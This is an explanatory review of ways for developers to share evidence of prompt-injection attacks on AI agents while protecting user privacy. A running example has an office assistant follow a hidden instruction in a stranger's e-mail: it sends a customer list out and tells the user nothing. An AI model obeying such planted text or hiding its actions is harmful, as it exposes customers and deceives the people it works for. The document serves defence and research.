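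STIX permits indicators in other rule languages, so the whole NOVA rule fits into the indicator's pattern field. But recipients' software is only required to support STIX's own patterns. To use the rule, the hospital would have to install NOVA and perhaps pay for a language model to read its incoming mail, and that model would also be exposed to hostile text. The argument that defenders already have the tools therefore holds for the stranger's address but is much weaker for the hidden instruction.

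The prompts and rules in the follow-up come from PromptIntel, a database that Roccia also built. Each entry can contain a prompt, a NOVA rule, a severity rating, the models concerned and related malware. Greenwood's mapping, which is an early version, turns an entry into a STIX record. It has at least one fault, because it uses the average user rating as the confidence score. Greenwood's sample entry has no ratings, so its confidence would be zero, and a recipient that filters out low-confidence indicators would discard it. PromptIntel still gives defenders prompts and rules to exchange now. SAFE also intends to publish detection rules, which could be written in NOVA.

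### What the record leaves out

The ai-prompt object contains a prompt's text but has no field for its source. In the wholesaler's case, the source is the most important fact about the prompt. If the clerk had typed the request to send the customer list to an outside address, it might have been ordinary business, perhaps with a printer preparing a catalogue. It was an attack because it came from a stranger's e-mail. dogesec concedes that a prompt can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another.

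Most of the run is missing too. The observed-data object has a start time, an end time and a count, but not the assistant's actions or their order. STIX patterns can require several observations within a set number of seconds, but they can't describe a series of tool calls because the standard has no object for a tool call. The record doesn't show that the mail tool accepted any address, or that the assistant mistook the hidden text for office procedure.

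The Incident object in STIX 2.1 has fields for a name and a description, but OASIS has left its relationships to be defined in a future release. The wholesaler could write what happened in the description field, where a person could read it but a filter couldn't act on it. Someone could define further extensions for tool calls and permissions, but fewer recipients might be able to read each one.

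Because of these omissions, a company that receives the record will probably block the stranger's address and feel safer, even though its own assistant can still email files to any other address. Greenwood's mapping could be extended with STIX's "course of action" object, which describes recommended countermeasures. PromptIntel has a field for these, but it is empty in the sample entry.

### Formats that keep more of the run

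The wholesaler's log would fill most of these gaps. If it used OpenTelemetry's fields for agents, tools from different makers could read it, and a recipient could trace the theft from the mailbox search to the outgoing e-mail. The log would also contain the customer list, under the standard name for a tool result. Standard names make it easier for the exporter to find and remove such data, but they also make it easier for others to find and steal.

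Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTriage*, go beyond logging and try to make the diagnosis of an attack something that outsiders can check. For each agent framework, they wrote an adapter that translates its records into a common vocabulary of 13 event types, among them outside content coming in, tool calls, tool results and human approvals. A program then works out what happened:

1. It matches each attempted action to its result by a shared call number, so that it doesn't count an e-mail as sent merely because the agent tried to send it.
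2. It picks the latest completed action with an outside effect, such as sending data or writing a file, and traces the recorded links back to whatever led to it.
3. It compares the action with a policy, fixed before the run, on what the agent may do.
4. It lists its conclusions with the events that support each one, and reports that the trace is insufficient if a necessary event is missing.

No language model takes part in the diagnosis, so anyone with the same records, adapter version and policy can recompute it and will get the same answer. The paper calls this replay, but it doesn't involve running the agent again or trying the payload on another model.

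The researchers tested the system on five open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, Goose and Microsoft Agent Framework. They used ten kinds of attack and two harmless tasks, with three runs for every combination that a framework could support. All 159 runs produced complete records. For a separate set of 120 cases, two people independently worked out what had happened, and a third settled their disagreements. AgentTriage got every required part of the diagnosis right in 85.8% of cases, compared with 68.3% for a language model that judged the same records. About 3.6% of AgentTriage's claims lacked proper support. A diagnosis typically took 6 to 12 milliseconds, so running time is not an obstacle.

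These are good results, but the attacks were harmless stand-ins with invented files, and the wholesaler's theft would expose two weaknesses. After e-mailing the customer list, the assistant saved the invoice in the right folder. The selection rule, as Ying and colleagues describe it, picks the latest completed action with an outside effect, which would be saving the invoice. The policy permits that, so the diagnosis would be "harmless". An investigator who already suspected the e-mail could cut the record off after step 8 and run the program again, but a company that relied on the automatic result would miss the theft.

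AgentTriage also doesn't accept matching text as evidence of cause, so finding the same address in the stranger's message and the outgoing e-mail isn't enough to show that one led to the other. The framework must have recorded that the address came from that message, and often it won't have, because the model copied the address and the software recorded only the result. AgentTriage could then confirm that the list was sent but might be unable to identify the hidden instruction as the source. This caution is sensible in a system meant to produce checkable evidence, but the source may be the fact other developers most want.

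The evidence package for a run is only 30 to 113 kilobytes, but it includes the prompt and the raw trace, so the wholesaler would have to remove customer data before sending it to strangers. If the wholesaler sent only the conclusions, the recipients couldn't check them.

In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a person writes the report instead. The researchers surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, and organizations that did share reports seemed to have no common machine-readable format. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, the researchers built their own form, with 6 required fields and up to 30 in all.

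FLARE-AI saves the answers in JSON-LD, a version of JSON whose terms link to shared definitions, so that a recipient's program can interpret terms such as "severity" or "affected system". The reporter can then send the report to several developers, incident databases and security coordinators at once. This implements much of the routing that Longpre and Appel proposed a year earlier. The software can also convert reports into formats used by established bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates the repair of software flaws.

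The wholesaler could use its report to name the assistant's model and version, state that harm had occurred, rate its severity and give steps to reproduce the attack. It could also explain in its own words that the mail tool accepted any address. User data would enter the report only if somebody typed or attached it, and the system scans free text for personal details. But the wholesaler would first have to work out what went wrong, and recipients would have to trust its account. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

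A FLARE-AI report and a STIX record would complement each other. The report would tell the assistant's supplier about the mail tool, and the record would provide the stranger's address for use in a mail filter. Neither document would be much use for the other's purpose, and preparing both would take the wholesaler perhaps an afternoon.

### Whether to publish attacks openly

An exchange among members doesn't help anyone else who runs an agent. mbgsec's blog post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025) argues for sharing attacks in public. Software makers usually ask researchers to report flaws privately, so that the makers can repair them before attackers find out. The post objects that nobody can repair prompt injection. When a maker blocks one prompt, another will turn up, often on the same day, and customers who hear that the problem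 is "fixed" relax when they shouldn't.

The post treats the danger as a tradeoff in the agent's design. An attacker who takes over an agent can do whatever the agent could do for its user, so a more capable agent is also riskier. Buyers need to see real examples of what goes wrong to judge how much risk they are accepting. The post supports private disclosure of mistakes in an agent's architecture, because the maker can correct those, but argues that defenders should treat individual prompts like malware. When security researchers find new malware, they quickly publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, rather than reporting each piece privately to Microsoft or Apple.

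The premise is hard to dispute, and Gavish at Google says much the same about indirect injection. The comparison with malware is weaker. A hash lets defenders recognize a malicious file without letting attackers rebuild it, but a hash of an injected instruction would match only that exact text, so an extra comma would defeat it. Defenders who want to catch variations need the wording, or a NOVA rule based on it. Attackers can read both, so they can copy the wording or test their own against the public rule until it gets through.

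Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a central store of flaws would attract people looking for unrepaired ones. That is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports it sends.

How much attackers learn from a published attack depends on its text. Any attacker could have written the stranger's instruction, which told an assistant to mail a file and keep quiet about it. But a strange string of words that reliably defeats a popular model may have taken someone weeks to find, and publishing it at once would save other attackers that work before the model's developer had a chance to respond.

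The wholesaler could reasonably tell the assistant's supplier privately about the mail tool, since the supplier can require approval for new addresses. It can share the stranger's address widely from the first day, although the attacker may notice and switch to another. It could mark the hidden instruction AMBER at first and change it to CLEAR a few weeks later, once members have tried it on their own assistants and the supplier has changed the tool.

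## The case for exchanging lessons and keeping traces at home

The wholesaler could instead keep its whole trace and release only something computed from it. That might be a lesson, a count, a list of matches with another company's records, the result of a comparison, such as "the address belonged to nobody the company deals with", or a program trained to recognize attacks.

The main argument for keeping traces at home is that nobody can undo a release. Once the customer list is at an exchange, its safety depends on the exchange's security, on everyone there who can open it, and on promises of deletion that the wholesaler can't check. Removing names first lowers the risk, but it is slow, and SAFE's early deadline leaves little time for it. If the list stays with the wholesaler, which already holds it, it can't leak from anywhere else.

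An analyst could look for what forty incidents have in common without collecting the traces. The exchange could ask all forty developers whether their agent was able to email a file to a new address, then count the answers. If somebody later suspects that an update by the mail provider was involved, the exchange can send a second question, because the developers still have the complete traces. This works best if everyone records traces in a common format such as OpenTelemetry's. The exchange can find only what somebody thinks to ask about.

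### Turning runs into shared lessons

Yao, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Federation over Text*, built a system in which agents exchange lessons but keep their tasks to themselves. It works in rounds:

1. Each agent does its own task, with its own model, and consults the shared library of insights if there is one yet.
2. The agent reviews its solution and writes a short summary of the techniques it used, with the steps and the conditions under which they apply. The task and the full trace stay with their owner.
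3. A server collects the summaries. A language model there groups them with existing insights that involve similar skills, and one summary can belong to several groups.
4. The model merges related items into more general insights, and the server sends the new library to all agents for the next round.

One insight, for example, is that an agent should stop repeating a web search that keeps failing and go straight to the official websites. The researchers call the summaries "reasoning traces", but each one is much shorter than the full record of a run.

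The best support for this view is the finding that agents did better with distilled lessons than with more of the original material. The researchers built a library of lessons from 23 office and research tasks and tested it on new tasks from the same collection. Agents working alone succeeded 84.7% of the time. Giving them all the summaries unmerged reduced this to 76.9%, and letting them look up raw traces reduced it to 62.4%. With the merged library, which was about 2,000 tokens long, they succeeded 92.2% of the time. A human investigator might still get more out of a raw trace than these agents did.

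None of these tasks was an attack. The system doesn't need anyone to confirm that a run went well, which is convenient for ordinary work but risky when an agent has been hijacked. If the wholesaler's assistant reviewed its own run, it might record the attacker's rule as a useful technique, advising other agents to carry out every step of any filing instructions that come with an invoice and not bother the user. The server could then pass this on to everyone. Merging did correct some honest mistakes by a weaker model, but a person who knows about the theft should probably write the lesson from it, or at least check it.

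### Why different wording can still give a secret away

Yao and colleagues tested whether an outsider could reconstruct a task from its summary. Their attacker, a language model, guessed what kind of request lay behind each summary, reconstructed the request, and refined its guess over three rounds. They also measured how much the summaries copied from the tasks by dividing the number of four-token sequences found in both by the number found in either. The table compares their system with raw transcripts and with two other systems for sharing agents' experience.

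| What the attacker saw | Word match between guess and original | Personal details leaked | Four-token overlap with the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | 67.8% | 26 | not reported |
| Federation over Text | 16.4% | 0 | 0.006 |
| FederatedSkills | 20.3% | 11 | 0.008 |
| CORAL | 56.8% | 0 | 0.201 |

The overlap between the finished library and the tasks and their answers was 0.000.

These are good figures for Federation over Text, but the third row shows that low overlap, the measure in the last column, proves little about privacy. FederatedSkills copied almost nothing and still leaked 11 personal details, while CORAL copied a great deal and leaked none. A leaked phone number barely changes the overlap because it is a tiny part of a long text. The measure also favors short documents. A library of 2,000 sequences copied word for word from tasks containing 200,000 would have an overlap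 of only 0.01.

A summary can also leak data by rewording it. Suppose the wholesaler's list contains the entry "Grand Hotel: 20% off porcelain", and a summary mentions that the only hotel among the customers pays a fifth less for its floor tiles. The two share no four-word sequence, but a competitor who reads the summary learns the discount and can easily work out which customer gets it.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on medical records. A language model removed identifying details from the records and paraphrased what was left. A search program given three reworded facts about each patient then found the right record 70% of the time. On a scale where 1 means nothing of the original remains, the rewritten records scored 0.83 when compared by wording but only 0.33 when compared by meaning.

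An insight merged from many runs should reveal less about any one run than a rewritten patient record reveals about the patient. But if only one member has suffered a certain attack, its lesson can't be merged with others. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't establish a general privacy guarantee and that a summary can still reveal a task's topic.

### Comparing lists without showing them

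A lesson doesn't tell a developer whether others have met the same attacker. Suppose the company that makes the wholesaler's assistant keeps a list of three suspicious senders: the stranger, a builder and a courier. Another developer, which serves hospitals, has the stranger and a nurse on its list. Neither wants to show the other its list, because some of the people on it are probably innocent.

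Private set intersection lets them find the common entries. In the version that *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) describes, one side learns which items match, and the other learns only the length of the first side's list. The first developer would learn that the stranger is on both lists but wouldn't learn about the nurse. The second would learn only that the first has three entries. A stricter variant reveals only the number of matches. According to *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026), services already use private set intersection to find a user's contacts and to check passwords against known breaches.

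Swapping hashes of the entries wouldn't reliably hide them. A hash can't be run backwards, but anyone can hash a guess and compare. IPv4, which is still common, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so a machine that computes a billion hashes a second can try them all in under five seconds. Email addresses are harder to list completely, but a competitor can check whether a certain hotel is on the list with a single guess.

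Private set intersection prevents this by making every fingerprint depend on a secret. One common method uses a building block that Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, explain:

1. The first developer converts an address into a number *h*, raises it to a random power *r* and sends the result.
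2. The second raises what it receives to its own secret power *K* and sends that back.
3. The first undoes *r*, which leaves *h* to the power *K*.
4. The second sends the same kind of fingerprint for each of its own entries, and the first looks for matches.

As a small example, let *h* = 4, *r* = 3 and *K* = 5, with each result reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The first developer computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends 18. The second computes 18⁵, which leaves 3, and sends that back. To undo its exponent of 3, the first raises the number it received to the fourth power and gets 81, which leaves 12. The second's fingerprint for the stranger is 4⁵ = 1,024, which also leaves 12, so the entries match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out *K* from the results.

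The first developer can now test only the addresses on its own list, but it could add any address, such as the hotel's, to see whether it matches. Arpaci and colleagues note that private set intersection is vulnerable to this even in versions designed to withstand cheating, so the parties still need some trust, or at least a limit on list length.

### Recognizing an attack in new words

The hidden instruction can change from one message to the next, even if the stranger's address stays the same. With a standard hash function, any change to the input produces a completely different output. Under the widely used function SHA-256, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. With a period at the end of the sentence, it begins with ef537f25. One changed character in the instruction therefore prevents a match, both with shared hashes and with ordinary private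 set intersection.

Researchers are working on "fuzzy" versions that match items within a certain distance of each other. *xDup* (2026), for instance, turns records of aid recipients into strings of bits so that humanitarian organizations can find near-duplicates. But according to *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026), the field is still at an early stage, and its methods are too slow for many practical uses.

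Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), who work at Microsoft, describe a simpler method in *BinaryShield*. They designed it for separate AI services within one company, where privacy rules may prevent the services from showing each other users' prompts. When a service catches a suspicious prompt, the system removes personal details and converts the remaining text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then reduces each number to a single bit that records whether the number is positive, and flips some of the bits at random. Texts with similar meanings get similar strings of bits, so another service can search its logs for near matches.

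At the setting the researchers used most, the system flips about 12% of the bits in each fingerprint. In a test with paraphrased attacks, it scored 0.94 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, while an older kind of fingerprint scored 0.77. When the researchers hid attacks among 100,000 logged prompts, the right match came first 79% of the time, compared with 85% for unaltered embeddings. More noise quickly made the fingerprints less useful. With about 27% of bits flipped, the right match came first only 44% of the time in a log of 50,000 prompts.

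### Counting sightings under differential privacy

The random flips come from a branch of mathematics called differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one record. Let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ in a single record, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in its answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

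Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so nobody can tell from the answer whether a particular record was there.

Suppose an exchange asks forty developers whether they have seen the stranger's address and counts those who say yes. Each developer's answer is one record and can change the count by at most 1, so the exchange can satisfy the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a spread of 1/ε. If ε is 1, the noise exceeds a positive number *t* with probability ½e^(−t). To limit false alarms across the thousands of addresses it tracks, the exchange warns its members only when the noisy count is above 5.

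| Developers who saw the address | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 97.5% |

The wholesaler's theft, if it is the first, will almost certainly go unnoticed. No warning rule can avoid this, because the inequality holds for every rule. With ε = 1, one sighting can make a warning at most 2.7 times as likely as no sighting at all. To catch 90% of first sightings while raising false alarms for only one address in a thousand, the exchange would need e^ε to be at least 900, or ε to be at least about 6.8. At that level, a warning is strong evidence that somebody reported the address. A guarantee that hides any single record also hides the first sighting of a new attack, which is the sighting other developers most need to hear about.

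Noise damages text even more. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents could apply differential privacy to their summaries before uploading them. Xin and colleagues tried a related approach, training a model with differential privacy to write artificial patient records. Another model then used the records to answer medical exam questions. It got 69% right with the original records and 44% with no records. With the artificial records it got 42%, slightly worse than with none, even though the privacy guarantee was very weak (ε = 1,024).

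BinaryShield's fingerprints are still useful partly because their privacy guarantee is weaker. The usual setting of ε = 2 applies to each bit separately, so for two prompts whose fingerprints differ in all 768 bits, the guarantee adds up to ε = 1,536, which is no practical limit. Reversing a fingerprint may still be difficult because keeping only the signs discards a lot of information, but Gill and colleagues didn't test this.

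### Waiting for more victims

A minimum-count rule avoids the noise by revealing an item exactly when enough participants have it. Arpaci and colleagues designed one for a Canadian program in which 106 research and education institutions look for attacks together. The program flags any outside internet address that contacts at least *t* institutions within a certain time. The institutions now send in their logs unprotected, so the operator sees far more than it needs.

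The new method uses the fact that two points determine a line and three determine a parabola. If *t* is 3, every institution uses a shared secret key to turn each address in its log into a parabola through the origin, and submits one point on it. Institutions that saw the same address get the same parabola but submit different points. The operator, who doesn't have the key, tries combinations of three points from different institutions. If the parabola through three points passes through the origin, the points belong to the same address. The operator can't learn anything about an address from two points alone. With 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses each, the computation took 170 seconds.

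Waiting for more victims is the slow part. Arpaci and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Risk Analytics that 75% of attacks on institutions spread to a second one within a day, and more than 40% within an hour. A minimum of two victims would therefore often produce a warning on the first day, but only after the second victim has been hit. If the minimum is three and the third attack comes on Friday, the wholesaler's sighting on Tuesday can't warn anyone until Friday. If an attacker uses a new address for every victim, no address ever reaches the minimum.

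Both the noisy count and the minimum count hide too much here because they give the stranger's address the same protection as a customer's. Only the clerk and the 212 tile buyers need protection. Once someone at the wholesaler confirms the theft, the company can share the stranger's address, perhaps through an intermediary that withholds the company's name. The counting methods are more useful for senders nobody is sure about, such as the builder, whose address should become visible only if it keeps turning up in strange places.

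### Training a detector together

Developers could also share what they have learned from their traces in the form of a detector. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the same model on its own data and sends the changed parameters to a server. The server averages them and returns the improved model for another round.

*Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (Jayathilaka, 2025) reports an early experiment that divided about 400 harmless and malicious prompts among three simulated participants. The detector they trained jointly and one trained on the pooled data both classified all 102 test prompts correctly, so the test was evidently too easy to show a difference between them.

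*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Its detector, FGLGuard, represents each run by a team of agents as a network of agents and messages, and estimates how risky each agent's behavior is. The researchers divided three public collections of agent runs among four simulated companies. The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random unsafe run as riskier than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

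| Collection | Each company alone | Trained together, data kept apart | Earlier detector, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.666 | 0.726 | 0.695 |
| R-Judge | 0.762 | 0.895 | 0.810 |
| AgentDojo | 0.584 | 0.680 | 0.676 |

Companies clearly gained from training together. The evidence that keeping their data separate worked better than pooling it is weaker, because the pooled detector had a somewhat different design. When the researchers compared the two approaches on one balanced mix of data from four sources, the scores were within 0.03 of each other on each source. This suggests that pooling traces would add little to a detector of this kind, which supports keeping them at home.

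FGLGuard also blocked actions in AgentDojo, a simulated office environment with injected instructions, and reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 40% to 23%. The share was 26% with the pooled detector and averaged 32% when each company used its own. With FGLGuard, the agents also completed slightly more of their legitimate tasks. But nearly a quarter of the attacks still worked, and a developer wouldn't learn from a detector that a mail tool should ask for confirmation before sending files to new addresses.

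Parameters can also reveal the data they were trained on. If a company updates a simple detector like Jayathilaka's with one training step on one new prompt, the weights change in proportion to (*p* − *y*)*x*, where *x* is the prompt's embedding, *p* is the detector's estimate and *y* is the correct answer. The detector's constant term changes in proportion to (*p* − *y*), so anyone who sees the update can divide the first change by the second and get *x*. Yu and colleagues rule out sharing embeddings because other researchers have reconstructed nearly the original text from them. Training on many prompts at once mixes their embeddings in the update, so a company with a single new attack is again the most exposed.

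Averaging many companies' updates gives their data only limited protection. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that an ordinary participant can recover other participants' sentences from the average. The attacker compares the shared model before and after a round and subtracts its own contribution. It works out which words the others used, assembles them into likely sentences, and checks which sentences would have produced the observed changes. Then it subtracts the effect of those sentences and searches the remainder for more. In the best case this recovered 80.2% of the sentences word for word, and every sentence it reported was correct.

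That attack worked on full language models, whose parameters include a separate entry for every word. FGLGuard is far smaller and receives text only after a fixed program has turned it into an embedding, so the same attack wouldn't work on it directly. Yu and colleagues report no test of what its updates reveal. Even a failed attack would be only weak evidence of safety, because existing attacks may understate the real risk, as *TIGER* (2026) points out.

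Participants could encrypt their updates so that the server sees only the total, but the total is enough for Shrikanth's attacker. They could also add noise under differential privacy, but that brings back the problem of the first sighting. If one new attack noticeably changes the detector, the change can reveal that attack. Otherwise, other developers' agents remain unprotected against it until more companies have been hit.

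## Whether a trace can lose its users' identities and keep its evidence

If the wholesaler wants to warn others before there are more victims, it has to release something from its own run. The most useful thing to release would be the trace, with anything that identifies the clerk or the 212 customers removed.

The recipient of such an export should still be able to find and repair the fault, but nobody should be able to work out whom the trace is about (re-identification). *Where the Evidence Lives* shows how each kind of cleaning affects both repair and re-identification.

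### One wrong-customer case in five versions

The benchmark runs small data-processing jobs for invented customers. In one run, the request is for customer A's 64 records, but a wrong filter setting makes the job write out 16 records of customer B instead.

A diagnostic program reads one version of the trace and may change up to two settings at one stage of the job. The researchers then rerun the job and check the output, so a plausible diagnosis that repairs nothing earns no credit. A separate program, acting as an attacker, searches the same version for the identifiers of 32 candidate customers, plain or encoded, and ranks the candidates by how well they match.

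| Version | Evidence about ownership | Output after diagnosis | What the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The request names A and the records don't | 64 records of A | A's identifiers, tied with two other customers |
| Pattern redaction | Placeholders on both sides | 16 records of B | A alone |
| Schema redaction | The relevant fields are gone | 16 records of B | A's identifiers, tied with B |
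| Comparison facts | "No record belongs to the requested customer" | 64 records of A | No match |
| Execution-scoped pseudonyms | One token in the request, another in the records | 64 records of A | No match |

Pattern redaction replaces text that looks like an e-mail address, a phone number or a key. Schema redaction deletes the fields that hold customers' identifiers. Both destroyed the evidence that the request and the records belonged to different customers, and both missed a notification that contained customer A's e-mail address in encoded form. As a result, the recipient could identify the customer but couldn't repair the fault.

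A comparison fact is a statement that the exporter computes and releases in place of the data. Execution-scoped pseudonyms are tokens that stand for the same customer throughout one run, so the recipient can make the comparison itself. The tokens change in the next run. The repair doesn't require A's name, because the diagnostic program sets the filter to "requested" and the software that reruns the job looks up the customer in the original request.

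### What each kind of cleaning cost

The main study covered 240 runs, of which 210 had one of seven kinds of planted fault. In the table, "exposed" means the attacker's program found a full identifier of the requested customer, and "singled out" means this customer alone had the highest score. Scrubadub and Presidio are free programs that detect and replace personal data.

| Version | Correct output (of 210 faulty runs) | Exposed (of 240) | Singled out (of 240) |
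|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 210 | 240 | 65 |
| Pattern redaction | 140 | 163 | 225 |
| Schema redaction | 140 | 226 | 221 |
| Scrubadub | 210 | 240 | 153 |
| Presidio | 184 | 235 | 202 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution-scoped pseudonyms | 210 | 0 | 0 |

For raw traces, the "exposed" column is a better guide than the number of customers singled out. That number is lower for the raw trace than for the redacted ones only because the raw trace also shows other customers' identifiers, which produce ties. A tie would not confuse a person who read the request.

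The repair figures also slightly overstate how well redaction works. Twenty of the planted faults left the output correct without any repair, so pattern and schema redaction allowed only 120 repairs out of 190. The losses were concentrated in the cases most like a data theft, 60 runs in which the job handled the wrong customer's records or mixed different customers' records. The diagnostic program detected all 60 with the raw trace or comparison facts, and none with pattern redaction, schema redaction or metadata.

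How safe an export looks depends on how hard someone tries to identify the customer. A basic search singled out the customer in 49 of the 240 pattern-redacted runs. Adding simple steps, such as converting spelled-out "at" and "dot" back to symbols and accepting partial identifiers as matches, raised the number to 225. A company that checked its redaction with only the basic search would have greatly underestimated the risk.

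The zeros for comparison facts and pseudonyms need similar caution. The researchers wrote the pseudonym software for the same forms of identifier that the attacker's program looks for, so the result shows that the software covers those forms, but not how it would handle a nickname or a description.

### A second diagnostic program and a leak through counting

The first diagnostic program and the comparison facts shared a vocabulary, which may have made the facts look more useful than they are. The researchers therefore wrote a second program that works differently. It lists the permitted changes, keeps those that would deal with every irregularity in the export, and acts only if one is clearly best. On 42 new faulty runs, it produced the correct output all 42 times with either the raw trace or pseudonyms, 39 times with comparison facts, and 28 times with pattern or schema redaction.

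Two of the three failures with comparison facts occurred because the export omitted the setting for the character that separates columns in a file. In the third, the facts showed equal numbers of transactions but unequal sums. The program treated the unequal sums as a second fault, found two equally good repairs and did nothing. With the pseudonymized trace, it could tell that the transactions were different ones, so it ignored the sums. Comparison facts cover what the exporter expected recipients to need, and a recipient with a different method may need something else.

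Pseudonyms can help a recipient recognize that two traces involve the same customer and the same input. The researchers measured this with a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. In one of the three kinds of job, execution-scoped pseudonyms scored 0.96 and comparison facts scored 0.66. In the other two, the two methods scored the same as each other. Pseudonyms that stayed the same across all runs scored 1 in every kind of job, so an exporter should at least make new ones for each run.

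Neither method hid the number of records. An attacker who knew how many rows each customer had could single out the customer by comparing those counts with the number of rows the filter selected. This worked in 97 of the 240 runs under each of the 15 export methods. Removing seven counters from the comparison-fact export stopped the attack completely, and the first diagnostic program still repaired everything. The researchers didn't try the second program on that version.

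In another 144 runs, a small language model called the tools, so the traces also contained the model's explanations and tool calls. The diagnostic program detected all 36 ownership faults with comparison facts and none with pattern or schema redaction. The redacted traces still singled out the customer in 113 runs with pattern redaction and 137 with schema redaction. In 127 of the schema-redacted runs, the explanations, tool calls and responses alone exposed the customer. Deleting a field that contains a name may not hide the name, because the agent can repeat it in its own words.

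The researchers also asked a language model to name the fault. It was right in 30 of the 144 runs when given comparison facts and in 26 when given only metadata, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So far, comparison facts have helped programs written to use them, which is weaker evidence than if they had helped the AI tools that an exchange would probably use.

No run involved an attack on the agent or contained a payload that the exporter had to preserve. The customers and jobs were synthetic, and the repairs came from a short public list of settings. The attacker's program matched identifiers but didn't search the web or reason about context.

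### How much a detector misses

Removing names from a real mailbox would also be harder than removing them from the benchmark. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested three detectors on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, which had typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation and mixed languages. The detectors were spaCy, which is trained to label names; Presidio, which adds fixed patterns to spaCy; and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model.

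The language model did best overall but missed 21.3% of the personal details in the messy texts. Each of the three tools found fewer than half of the place names. Presidio caught every social security number and internet address, but its patterns missed an e-mail address written as "eugenewalker at example dot com".

Some of these misses matter less for redaction than they seem to. The language model often labeled a credit card number as a social security number, or a town as part of a street address, but an exporter who deletes everything labeled would still remove those details. However, Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a detection as correct if it overlapped with the right text, so a detection could count even if it would leave part of a name unredacted. Their examples were synthetic, in English, and contained many invented towns, such as "Salaston", which no detector could have seen before.

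Detectors do better after training on the kind of text they will scan. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) trained several on German e-mails, and the best found about 94% of the personal details. If a detector missed 6% of the names in the wholesaler's customer list, about 13 customers would still be named in the export.

But the wholesaler has a big advantage over a general detector, because it already knows its customers' names. It can search the trace for all 212 names and addresses, in plain and encoded forms. The pseudonym software in *Where the Evidence Lives* worked much the same way. This search will miss people who aren't on the list, such as the contact in the supplier's message, so the company would still need a detector and probably a person to read what is left.

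### Which evidence has to stay

An exporter could avoid most of these problems by removing all the content and keeping only the structure of the run. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested how much a recipient could learn from the structure alone. In 216 of its 312 generated runs, an agent component chose a reference to the wrong record. Nothing looked wrong until several steps later, when another component followed the reference, changed the wrong record and failed a final check.

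Five language models had to identify whether a run had failed and where the fault began. With full traces, they picked the right step in 34% to 97% of the faulty runs. When placeholders replaced the content, they could usually still tell that something had gone wrong, but none picked the right step more than 0.5% of the time. They did no better with traces limited to basic fields that have direct OpenTelemetry equivalents, although OpenTelemetry also has fields for full messages. The models mostly chose the step where the damage became visible. At the wholesaler, this would mean blaming the outgoing e-mail in step 8 and missing the stranger's message in step 5.

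Zhu and Pu then removed one type of information at a time. Without the content of the faulty decision, every model's score fell to zero. Without the records that showed what the reference meant, scores fell by 19 to 80 percentage points. But four of the five models did as well or better without the tool inputs, tool results and changes of state. The models found the right step at least 86% of the time when given only a record of who acted, what the component chose, what the choice referred to, and how the result differed from the expected one.

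This is encouraging, because tool results hold much of the personal data in a trace. But the stranger's message is also a tool result, so the wholesaler can't delete every tool result. It has to remove the customer list that the agent exposed while keeping the message that influenced the agent's decision.

The faults in that experiment were artificial and mostly of one type. Zhu and Pu also tested the models on 218 traces of natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection. The models found 10% to 24% of the decisive steps when given the full content and none without it.

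A redacted trace can also produce false confidence. The researchers prepared pairs of traces that had different faults but looked identical after redaction, and told the models to say if the evidence was insufficient. When the traces still contained much other detail, Claude Opus 5 named a single cause 12.5% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time. An exporter should therefore mark what it has removed, and a recipient shouldn't treat an AI tool's answer as proof that enough evidence remains.

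Redaction can also remove the agents' names. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model identified the agent responsible for a team's failure in 35% to 54% of cases, but in only 0% to 4% when every agent had the same generic name. The paper proposes giving each agent a secret key that slightly changes its choice of words, so that an auditor with the keys can work out which agent wrote which passage. This raised the identification rate to between 21.5% and 24.5%, and replacing personal details with placeholders barely weakened the signal in the wording.

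The method works only if every agent has used it from the start. A name like "mail reader" doesn't identify a person, so the exporter could usually leave it in.

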